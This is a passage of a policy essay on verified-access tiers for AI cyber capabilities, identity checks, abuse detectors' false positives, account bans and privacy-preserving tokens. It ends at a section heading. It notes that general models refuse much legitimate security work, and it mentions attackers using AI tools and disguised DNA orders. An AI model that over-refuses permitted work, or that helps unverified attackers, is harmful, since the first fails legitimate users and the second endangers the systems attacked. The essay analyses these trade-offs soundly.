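Both companies apply stricter checks to customers who want help with computer security. A security engineer who wants to know whether a flaw in her company's software is dangerous may ask a model to exploit it, and a criminal may send the same request. The companies' ordinary models therefore refuse much legitimate work, and verified customers get fewer refusals.

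OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme early in 2026. In April it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme is now part of the Daybreak product suite and has two tiers. OpenAI recommends the Blue tier to most security teams, for work such as analysing malware and testing patches. The Red tier is for advanced authorised attacks on one's own systems, and individuals can't apply for it. Only Red reduces refusals from OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

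Individuals who apply for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must pass a government ID check and KYC screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in, which makes it harder for a thief to take over a verified account remotely. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026, to add one. The verification process has failed at least once, when OpenAI found a technical fault in it, withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again.

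Anthropic's equivalent had a single level until October 6, 2026, when the company divided it into three. The details are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
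| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic wants proof that the applicant does red-team work. An established testing firm might show a recognised accreditation. A smaller one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews every Specialized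 application with the US government.

These resemble a bank's questions for a risky customer much more than a passport scan does. Everyone enrolled must also let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse. The exception is organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, which can use the programme internally without retention.

None of this limits verified customers to human-driven use. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide explains how to switch Daybreak on for a "headless" request, one that runs without an interactive screen. A tester with Red access can presumably start an agent in the evening and read its findings the next day. Anthropic does require human review in one situation. When a security firm uses Claude for a client, the firm's staff must review the finished work before delivering it, and the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

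### Evidence from shell companies and DNA orders

The largest field experiment on identity checks concerned shell companies, which exist on paper and can hide who owns money or property. International standards require the firms that set them up to identify their customers. To test whether firms comply, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in more than 180 countries, asking to set up a company confidentially. They reported the results in *Global Shell Games* (2014).

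Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The researchers varied the emails at random. Telling firms about the rules made no difference, and offering extra money for breaking them sharply reduced demands for certified documents. When the sender looked like a corrupt official, fewer firms replied, but those that did were less likely to ask for certified ID. When the email hinted at terrorism, firms were less likely to reply and less likely to offer an anonymous company.

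The figures come from email exchanges, not completed purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. But a criminal needs only one careless firm. If each reply had an independent 22 percent chance of requiring no ID, ten replies would include at least one that required none about 92 percent of the time. A person who wants a leading AI model has far fewer companies to choose from, so shopping around should help less, unless a lax reseller offers the same model.

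Britain has since tightened its rules, requiring company directors and controlling owners to verify their identities from November 2025. The United States passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the country.

With the FBI's approval, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his students Rey Edison and Shay Toner ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies that make DNA to order, using simple techniques to disguise the requests. In 2024 they reported that 36 of the companies had shipped the material. The companies were supposed to screen both the sequence and the customer, so the result shows that the two checks combined failed, but not how much of the failure was due to weak identity checks. It is also weak evidence of what the companies would have done with an undisguised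 order.

In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers had to buy from companies that screen orders and customers. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025.

### Evidence from banks and forged documents

Banks spend heavily on identity checks, yet authorities recover little criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of it, probably around 0.2 percent. Europol estimated that EU authorities froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. In a 2020 paper, Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affected less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances worldwide, and calculated that compliance cost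 banks over a hundred times what authorities recovered.

All three figures divide seizures by a rough guess at the total, because criminals don't report their proceeds. This is one reason the figures differ so much. They also leave out crime that the checks prevented, such as when a fraudster gives up because opening accounts has become too expensive. The figures are good evidence that KYC rarely leads to seizures, but weak evidence of how much crime it deters.

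AI also makes documents easier to forge. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, reported in its *2025 Identity Fraud Report* that digital forgeries made up 57 percent of the document fraud it caught in 2024, and that their number had grown 244 percent in a year. Entrust benefits from alarm about forgery, and it can count only the fakes it caught, so the rise could reflect more forgery, better detection or both. The figures don't include how many fakes got through, which is what an AI provider would most want to know.

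This is probably why OpenAI and Anthropic require a physical document and may also ask for a selfie. But a remote checker receives only images of the document and the face, so the provider depends on Persona or a similar company to recognise fakes. Company registrations and professional accreditations offer some protection against fakes because the provider can look them up at the source.

### Resold accounts, stolen keys and intermediaries

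Identity checks, like personhood credentials, fail when people lend their verified status for money. Banks face this problem with money mules, who let criminals use their accounts for a fee. An AI reseller could likewise pay people to verify its accounts, and the provider would then have their names instead of the reseller's.

A provider can allow each person only one account and also limit sharing in its programme rules. Anthropic counts the approved users in its upper two tiers, and if a Claude Console organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the organisation is back within the limit.

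An intruder who steals an API key gets all the access that the owner's verification unlocked. Anthropic limits the damage by making keys expire, though this doesn't identify the intruder. Defense Access members must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, they can't use long-lived keys at all. In the 2026 case where intruders used an organisation's stolen key for roughly three weeks, a seven-day key would have ended their access within a week unless they could also steal its replacement.

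Even an honest intermediary can leave a provider not knowing who uses its model. If a verified security company builds a chatbot on a restricted model and sells it to 500 clients, the provider knows the company but none of the clients. Banks that process payments for other banks face the same problem and sometimes ask about the other bank's customers. OpenAI avoids the problem by forbidding Daybreak members to resell their access, embed it in a product or pass it on to outsiders. Anthropic approves some products case by case, but only if the clients can't direct the model. It doesn't yet take applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

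That restriction is safer because a provider that relied on the intermediary to vet its clients would be trusting a business that earns money from each client it accepts. The shell-company experiment shows that extra money can make such a business less diligent.

### Cloud customers and bills in Congress

The US government pressed for customer checks in cloud computing before it turned to AI models. An executive order of January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules for companies that rent out computing power, after foreign hackers had used American servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and, under a second order, on AI, report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

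The Commerce Department received 522 comments on the proposed rule, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some warned that honest developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the rule would not work, would create new privacy risks and would make American providers less competitive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more favourable and urged Commerce to agree common rules with allies, because malicious customers could otherwise move to providers outside US jurisdiction.

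A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone to some extent, so a rule that requires identity checks only for foreigners means some checks on Americans too.

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, still describes the rule as proposed. A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026), dated January, would direct Commerce to make cloud companies verify foreign customers and find out whether certain foreign entities were training AI models in American data centres. This suggests that the department had not yet finished its own rule.

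In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreigners living in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it could not selectively block foreign users in real time (Tech Policy Press, 2026), so it shut off both models for everyone. The government first let trusted US organisations use Mythos again, then lifted most of the restrictions after about three weeks (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*).

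An identity check could have spared many of Anthropic's customers, but only if it had recorded their nationality. Anthropic accepts driving licences, and US licences normally don't show nationality. A company that collects ID for one purpose may later lack the information it needs for another, which tempts companies and governments to collect more than they currently need.

Congress is also considering bills against the copying of American AI models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, is aimed at foreign groups that extract the technical features of closed models, and its text mentions access through an API. A House committee approved an amended version on April 22, 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A Senate proposal, which PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act* lists as introduced, would create a public list of foreign attackers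 and of those who supply fraudulent accounts, backed by export controls and sanctions. It would also give AI companies a confidential channel for sharing information with the Commerce Department. Targeting account suppliers makes sense because one supplier can serve many copiers, and a provider's bans don't stop the supplier from opening new accounts.

The GUARD Act would affect far more ordinary people. Anyone who wanted to use a chatbot would have to prove their age, and ticking a box or typing a date of birth would not be enough, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*. The bill defines chatbots broadly enough to include customer support and AI search. A person's age reveals much less than their identity, but people would often prove it with the same documents and face scans.

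### Whether access should depend on verification

Verification gives a provider information that the request doesn't contain. Without it, the provider must treat everyone with the same caution, so it either refuses an engineer testing her own system or helps a criminal who sends the same words. OpenAI gives this reasoning in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), arguing that defenders should have broad access but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

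Shaun Ee, Chris Covino, Cara Labrador and colleagues had made a similar case in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), where they proposed "differential access", which means deliberately giving defenders better access to AI's cyber abilities. They would promote the safest tools widely, manage access to more powerful ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. If attackers receive the same model on the same day, defenders lose the time they need to find and repair weaknesses.

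How much a tier achieves depends on how many attackers it keeps out. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people who want help attacking a system are criminals. A check that admits 90 percent of the honest applicants and 10 percent of the criminals leaves 882 honest users and 2 criminals. If it instead admits 95 percent of the criminals, about the rate at which the DNA companies shipped, it leaves 882 honest users and 19 criminals. Criminals then make up a slightly larger share of the group than before, because the check has turned away a larger share of the honest applicants than of the criminals.

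A passport scan alone could easily end up like the second case, because criminals have passports and some honest researchers have none that the provider accepts. Asking for a testing firm's accreditation, past work and references should work much better, because a criminal would need months to build such a record. The extra evidence takes time to review, and Anthropic already warns that Red Team decisions are running behind its two-week target.

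Critics doubt that the checks would catch attackers. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, points to the 2026 attacks on South Korean financial firms, in which someone stole data on about 68,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike traced the suspected attacker through folders he had left open on the internet, which contained his AI chat histories. Avis argues that an identity register would have done no better, and fears that checks on security researchers will spread to everyone, as they did in online poker.

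The Korean case shows that investigators can sometimes do without ID, but it is weak evidence about more careful attackers, and tiers are mainly meant to prevent misuse, not to solve crimes. Open-source tools are a harder problem. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code, but an open-source Chinese tool called ARTEX did most of the work, and no provider can check the ID of people who run software on their own computers. Tiers can therefore delay attackers only while the restricted models remain clearly better than the freely available ones. For a defender with a long list of flaws to repair, a delay of a few months may still be valuable.

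The worry that checks will spread is reasonable, since the companies already ask for ID in situations unrelated to security research. A company could address this by limiting verification to named capabilities, publishing what triggers a check, and deleting the documents once it has a result, which would also reduce the harm from a leak. Anthropic's phrase "routine platform integrity checks" is too vague to meet that standard.

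Tiers also limit who can use these tools for defence. Individuals can't apply for either company's higher tiers, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. A volunteer who maintains a program used by millions of people may matter more to security than a large bank's testing team, but she can't get a higher tier than Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. The companies could let an established organisation vouch for such people and supervise their work. That would give the companies someone to hold accountable without requiring everyone to work for a large firm.

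Government involvement creates more risk for applicants outside the United States. A foreign electricity company that wants Anthropic's top tier needs a review in which the US government takes part, and the June order showed how quickly that government can cut foreigners off. Officials may know of threats that Anthropic can't see, which is a good argument for including them. But Anthropic itself asked in June for a transparent process for blocking a model, and rejected applicants have at least as much reason to want a transparent process.

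## What mistakes and data collection cost honest users

People who apply for a verified tier know that a company is judging them, but most honest users never apply, and they learn about the rules on automated use only when a detector wrongly flags them. How often that happens depends on the detector and on how rare the forbidden use is.

### Wrong flags when abuse is rare

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 10,000 of them run automation that its terms forbid. Its detector catches 95 percent of those accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would then flag 9,500 accounts correctly and 99,900 wrongly, so about 91 percent of the flagged accounts would be false positives, belonging to honest users.

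This detector classifies 99 percent of all accounts correctly, which sounds good until one notices that a program that never flagged anybody would score 99.9 percent. The share of flags that are right is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of accounts that break the rule, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. When b is as small as one in a thousand, f matters far more than t. A detector that caught every offender would still be right only 9.1 percent of the time. If f falls to 0.01 percent, the wrong flags drop to 999 and about 90 percent of flags are right.

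The same detector can do well on a different group of accounts. If one in ten new sign-ups came from a bulk operator, about 91 percent of the flags from a detector with the original 1 percent error rate would be correct. A provider could reasonably use it to screen sign-ups, but not to ban established customers.

Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025), in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, point out the same problem in research on browser fingerprints. Earlier researchers had built a system that decides whether two fingerprints come from the same browser. Its error rate was only 0.61 percent in each direction, but they had tested it on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. A tracker that compared 1,000 returning browsers with 1,000 stored fingerprints would have 1,000 matching pairs and 999,000 non-matching ones, so the system would produce about 6,100 false matches alongside 994 true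 ones.

Providers also check accounts more than once. If a detector wrongly flags 0.01 percent of honest accounts each week, and each week's mistakes are independent, it will flag about 52,000 of the 9,990,000 honest accounts at least once in a year. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because whatever made someone look automated in March is likely to do so again in April. That means fewer honest users are flagged, but each is flagged repeatedly.

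A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. If it confirms 90 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the wrong ones, 8,550 correct flags and about 5,000 wrong ones remain, so 63 percent are right. This works only if the second check fails for different reasons than the first. A detector that tracks mouse movement may flag someone who navigates by voice, and that person may then also fail a puzzle that requires dragging a piece into place.

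The harm also depends on what the provider does with a flag. If each of the 99,900 honest users has to spend 30 seconds on a puzzle, they lose about 830 hours in total, which a provider might defend. If staff instead spend five minutes reviewing each of the 109,400 flags, the work takes more than 9,000 hours. Banning every flagged user takes the provider the least effort. The provider has too little reason to avoid mistakes, because a wrongful ban loses it a $20 subscription, while the customer may lose years of work.

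### What a perfect test score leaves open

Some detectors for AI agents made no mistakes in the laboratory, but that doesn't establish an error rate anywhere near as low as 0.01 percent. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction p of human sessions, the probability that it flags none of n independent human sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the largest error rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty.

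A detector that wrongly flags none of 150 human test sessions could still have a true error rate as high as 2 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 200,000 of the 9,990,000 honest accounts. To rule out a rate above 0.01 percent, researchers would need about 30,000 human sessions without an error.

No published test of these detectors comes close. *Whose Agent Are You?* reports 100 percent accuracy, but only 30 people took part, so the upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 10 percent. Wang and colleagues had 546 human sessions and tested on a fifth of them, which gives a bound of just under 3 percent. That figure is optimistic, because all the sessions came from 56 students, and repeat visits by one student are much less informative than visits by different people.

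The bound also covers only people like those in the test. Results from volunteers using a researcher's laptop are a poor guide to how a detector will treat a pensioner with an eight-year-old tablet, and testing more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't help. A company that runs a detector on real traffic could do better by having people investigate a random sample of flagged accounts, though others would benefit only if it published the results.

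### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes some of the relevant counts every six months. The table combines the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates of its Transparency Hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
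| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold in the latest half-year, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Either Anthropic's bans became less accurate or its reviewers became more willing to reverse them, and these figures don't show which.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans, or about 0.4 percent. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, because only 3.5 percent of banned users appealed. If the others were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would be mistakes. That is almost certainly too high, since someone who runs thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal and can open more.

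 The 0.4 percent is probably too low, though, because an honest person with an empty free account may not bother to appeal either.

Some reversals may also be second chances for people who did break a rule. The counts cover bans for every reason, including the repeated policy violations and sign-ups from unsupported countries listed on Anthropic's help page, so they don't show how many people the company wrongly accused of automation. The hub also doesn't give the number of honest accounts, which outsiders would need to calculate f.

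OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page has government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company also files yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. These reports count warnings to users as suspensions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so the suspension figures overstate how many people lost access.

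The European Commission reports that online platforms have together reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed to them under the Act. That is nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate, but the comparison is loose because the Commission's total includes decisions about single posts as well as whole accounts.

Independent review of account bans barely works. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms are "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content it needs to judge the vast majority of suspension cases.

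### Wrongful suspensions

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its status log that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the log, shows that OpenAI declared the problem resolved that afternoon, found more affected users in the evening, and closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began. OpenAI did not give the number of affected users in the log. It did not give a cause either, so the fault may have had nothing to do with detecting abuse.

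On OpenAI's developer forum, rvarella's *Account Deactivated* describes getting a ban email on the day of the incident and then an automated rejection of the appeal. Staff confirmed that OpenAI had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but they upheld this ban and declined to explain it. *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026) claims that people who waited got their accounts back, while those who appealed at once received a final refusal. Staff replied that this user's ban came a day before the incident and that a specialised team had reviewed it by hand. Both bans may have been correct. But staff also wrote that support can't reverse a final decision or start a second review, so an early mistake becomes permanent.

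Reports of a larger wave of bans are harder to assess. On November 8, users on Reddit and Chinese developer forums reported that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts without warning, including some on the $200-a-month Pro plan, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had deactivated or give a specific reason. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) lists the types of accounts that users thought were hit hardest, including those registered in bulk, those involving resold API credit and those that shared a device or payment card. Many users said that they had followed the rules and that OpenAI had merely linked them to someone it had banned. Nobody has verified this, and people who broke the rules would presumably say the same thing.

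In a better-supported case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after he had done reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to see how it works. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), the company restored his account after 11 days, apologised, and wrote that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

Losing an account for eleven days does more damage when the account also holds the user's files. Anthropic lets banned consumer users log in to export their data, which costs the company little. OpenAI's staff instead referred rvarella to a privacy portal. Some of the users in November said they had lost access to years of chats.

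### Who gets flagged by mistake

A detector's overall error rate can be low even when its error rate for one group is much higher. Suppose 50,000 of the 9,990,000 honest users control their computers by voice or with a switch, and the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of them and no other honest users. That is 1,000 people, so the overall rate is still 0.01 percent, and the provider can truthfully advertise that figure.

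Nobody has published error rates for such groups, but the signals detectors use suggest who is at risk. Software that turns speech into clicks moves the pointer in jumps, as AI agents do, and some people paste text because typing hurts. A detector that has learned to associate jumps and pasting with agents will tend to flag these users.

A university or mobile carrier may put thousands of users behind a few network addresses, so one person's script makes them all look suspicious. Crichton and colleagues also cite research finding that 90 percent of network addresses worldwide stay with the same user for less than ten days, so a site that blocks an address because of a bot it saw last month is likely to be blocking someone other than the bot's operator.

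Device checks have a similar effect on anyone with an old phone or a version of Android without Google's software. Privacy tools such as virtual private networks, which hide where traffic comes from by routing it through another computer, can make a careful user look like a fraudster.

Linking accounts by device or payment card also catches honest people who share them. Early in November, OpenAI limited how many paid accounts can use one device or card, according to 机器之心, and a parent who pays for three children's subscriptions looks a little like a reseller. The same report says users saw subscriptions from Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt deactivated. OpenAI charges less in those countries, which attracts buyers from elsewhere, but most Egyptian subscriptions presumably belong to people who live there.

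### Behaviour that identifies a person

Even a detector that made no mistakes would need data about everyone it cleared. *Whose Agent Are You?* notes that researchers have long used typing rhythm and mouse movement to tell people apart. A site that records these signals to check whether a visitor is human could therefore also use them to recognise that person later.

The largest study concerns a different behaviour, the websites a person habitually visits. Crichton and colleagues analysed two years of browsing by about 150,000 daily users to find out whether a tracker could still recognise someone who had, for example, deleted their cookies (small files that sites use to recognise a returning browser) or received a new network address.

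On average, users lost 78 to 85 percent of their anonymity within 60 seconds of resuming browsing and 90 percent within ten minutes. If anonymity means the number of people a session might belong to, an 80 percent loss still leaves 30,000 candidates out of 150,000. But a tracker that watched someone for more than 10 to 15 days after the change could pick out the right person in 71.5 percent of cases. For 87.9 percent of sessions, it could cut anonymity by 99.9 percent, which leaves about 150 candidates.

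A smaller German study, *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023), found that a person's four most visited websites were enough to single out 95 percent of its 2,148 users. People are easier to single out in a small group, but Crichton and colleagues found that accuracy hardly declined once they had more than 25,000 users. They suggest that people who want to stay anonymous visit fewer pages, vary the sites and avoid niche content, which would make the web considerably less useful.

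Companies that see the same visitor on many sites, such as advertising networks and services that filter bots for thousands of customers, pose the risk of tracking people's browsing. A single shop can't do this because it sees only its own pages. An AI provider doesn't normally see browsing histories, although one that offers a browser or a browsing agent could collect them.

Providers can reduce the risk by keeping less data. A script could compute the features it needs on the user's device, send only a score, and discard the recording. But the site would then have to trust a score from a device the user controls, and a user trying to cheat could falsify it.

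### Stored documents and faces

Identity checks create a more obviously sensitive store of data, such as the IDs and selfies that Persona holds for Anthropic. SC Media reports that users have criticised Persona's retention of data and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic. The retention matters because people can't change their face after a data theft the way they can change a password.

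In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had got into a customer-service contractor's systems and might have seen the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. Users had sent in the photos to appeal decisions about their age. An appeals process that asks for ID, as Anthropic's may, also exposes people it has wrongly flagged to the risk of such a breach.

In July 2025 intruders took about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated. Around 13,000 of them were selfies and ID photos submitted to verify accounts. Tea had promised in its privacy policy to delete verification selfies immediately after the check, but it didn't, and users had no way to find out.

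### The loss of anonymous use

Some honest people need to use a model without giving their name. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may want advice that nobody can trace to her, and an employee may want help understanding whether what his firm does is legal before he reports it. If a provider requires a passport scan, some of these people won't ask, and they won't appear in any transparency report.

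Verifying users' identities also lets governments learn more about them. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, which are small numbers for a service with so many users. But an account opened with a throwaway email address reveals little about its owner, whereas a verified account identifies them, and the verification record can still exist after a new government takes office.

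### Tokens that separate the check from the visit

Cryptography can remove some of these harms. With a blind signature, an issuer checks a person once and signs a token without seeing it. The person can later show the token to a website, which can confirm the issuer's signature, but even the issuer can't tell whose token it is.

A toy example with tiny numbers shows how. The issuer's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. (Real keys have hundreds of digits.)

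1. The user's phone picks a token, 5, and a random number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, takes the remainder after dividing by 33, and sends the result, 7, to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs by raising 7 to the power of its private key. The remainder after dividing by 33 is 28, which it sends back.
3. The phone divides 28 by its random number and gets 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5, although the issuer has seen only 7 and 28.
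4. The website receives 5 and 14. It cubes 14, takes the remainder after dividing by 33, and gets 5, so the signature is genuine.

Other tokens combined with other random numbers would also have produced 7, so the issuer can't work back to the 5. Privacy Pass, a standard the IETF published in 2024, uses such tokens so that people who pass one check don't have to solve a puzzle on every site.

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement about a person is true without revealing anything else. For example, an issuer might sign a digital credential that contains a date of birth. The holder's phone can then prove to a website that it has a validly signed credential and that the date in it is more than 18 years ago, without disclosing the date or the holder's name. The proof has to incorporate a fresh random number from the site's request, so nobody can reuse an old proof.

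With both techniques, the website holds no passport scan that could leak. The issuer still examined one, and if it keeps a copy, a breach there does the same damage as before. The issuer also knows who collected tokens and when. If only a handful of people collect tokens in a given hour and one of them appears on a website a minute later, the two companies could compare their logs and guess who it was. A narrow proof can also help identify someone, because few people are, for example, licensed anaesthetists in Malta. The website can still record a visitor's typing and network address.

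The tokens also make abuse harder to trace. A website's operator can refuse a token that someone has already used, but can't tell whether 500 fresh tokens came from 500 people or from one person who bought them. If the operator reports an abusive visitor's token, the issuer doesn't recognise it. Anthropic connected the DeepSeek accounts through shared payment methods and request metadata, and a provider that accepted anonymous tokens in place of accounts would have had far fewer such links.

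An issuer can limit how many tokens each person gets in a day, which makes abuse harder without identifying anyone. Personhood credentials also make bans last, because each person has a fixed code for each site. But the site can use that same code to build a history of what the person does there. Someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce on Monday and a tax debt on Thursday would have both conversations under one code, and a few identifying details in either could reveal who wrote them.

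## How earlier rules on automation have been enforced

Rules that depend on automation long predate today's AI models. Futures exchanges require traders to label computer-generated orders, American telephone law restricts automatic diallers, and a 2016 US law targets ticket bots. AI companies also distinguish use covered by a flat monthly subscription from use that customers must pay for by the request. Detecting automation was sometimes difficult in these cases, but more of the problems came from how the rules defined it, or from gatekeepers who had little reason to look for it.

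### Trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since 2018. It counts trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically sets individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention" (quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, 2016). Systems that only route orders to an exchange or process trades afterwards don't count. Britain kept the same wording after it left the EU, according to the glossary entry *algorithmic trading* from its financial regulator, the FCA.

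A trader who presses the button herself usually still falls within this definition. A supplementary rule, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces in its British version, treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. Suppose the trader decides to buy 100,000 shares and gives the order to software that spreads the purchase over the afternoon. The trading is algorithmic because the software decides when to buy and how much each time, even though she chose the company, the amount and the day. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, likewise says in a briefing for national supervisors that trading can be algorithmic even if a person intervenes in it, according to RegAlert, which has a copy.

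Under European privacy law, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the rule on automated decisions. The trading test is harder to avoid, because it still applies when a person approves the orders if the firm's software picks their price or timing.

The test's drawback is that it covers almost everyone. In Finextra's *Don't be fooled by statistics*, a blogger doubts that many traders, or possibly any, could claim to work without an algorithm, because so many rely on small conveniences such as a delayed start. Firms must also report the person or algorithm responsible for each investment and execution decision. If nearly every report names an algorithm, regulators learn little from them about which trades a person thought about.

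Regulators have partly dealt with this by applying the basic safeguards to all trading. Firms must apply pre-trade controls, such as a maximum order value, to every order they send to a trading venue. ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have controls against erroneous orders, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA also considers it best practice to apply the detailed algorithmic-trading controls to other trading.

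In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order worth $444 billion. The trader could dismiss a pop-up of warnings without scrolling through them all. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. A limit that applied only to people or only to software could have missed the error, because a person made it and software carried it out.

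CME Group, which runs several of the largest American futures exchanges, has a simpler test. It considers "any order generated without direct human interaction" automated, according to *Point of Order Origination*, its technical page for firms that connect to its trading system. Each order carries a label, Y for manual or N for automated. Rule 536.B, as filed with the US derivatives regulator, requires whoever enters an order to fill in this label accurately, along with a user ID, the price, the quantity and the account number. A September 2020 notice, *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator*, updated the requirement for a newer version of the order system. An older notice, *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)*, warned that inaccurate labels could lead to disciplinary action.

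CME Group receives every order with its time and user ID, so it can check whether orders labelled manual or automated fit the pattern of trading. If one person's ID sends forty orders a second and labels them all manual, the labels are false. Firms that connect directly must also keep detailed records for five years, which lets investigators check the exchange's data against the firm's. A program that sends one mislabelled order every ten minutes would be much harder to catch.

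The exchange's disciplinary cases don't show how often this happens. CME Group fined Andrew Middlebrooks, a trader, $100,000 over allegations that he let an employee enter orders under his user ID for nearly three months in 2021 and failed to supervise the employee properly (FX News Group, *Trader to pay $100k fine for violations of CME rules*). Marquette Trading Partners paid a fine over an automated system that it used in the lean hog futures market in October 2019 without testing it first (FX News Group, *CME fines Marquette Trading for deploying untested ATS*). Without admitting or denying a violation, the Hertshten Group accepted a $95,000 fine over disruptive messages before the market opened (Finance Magnates, *Looping Messages Trigger CBOT Fine for Proprietary Trading Firm Hertshten Group*).

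None of these three fines was for labelling an automated order as manual. That could be because traders label their orders honestly or because false labels are hard to prove. Honesty is plausible, because CME Group accepts both kinds of order and traders gain little by mislabelling them. An AI provider that charged more for automated requests, or refused them, would give its customers a much stronger reason to mislabel them.

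The Middlebrooks case also shows that a user ID, like a verified account, can identify a responsible person without identifying the person at the keyboard. The exchange could still penalise the responsible person, because its rules made him answerable for both the ID and the employee.

### Automatic diallers

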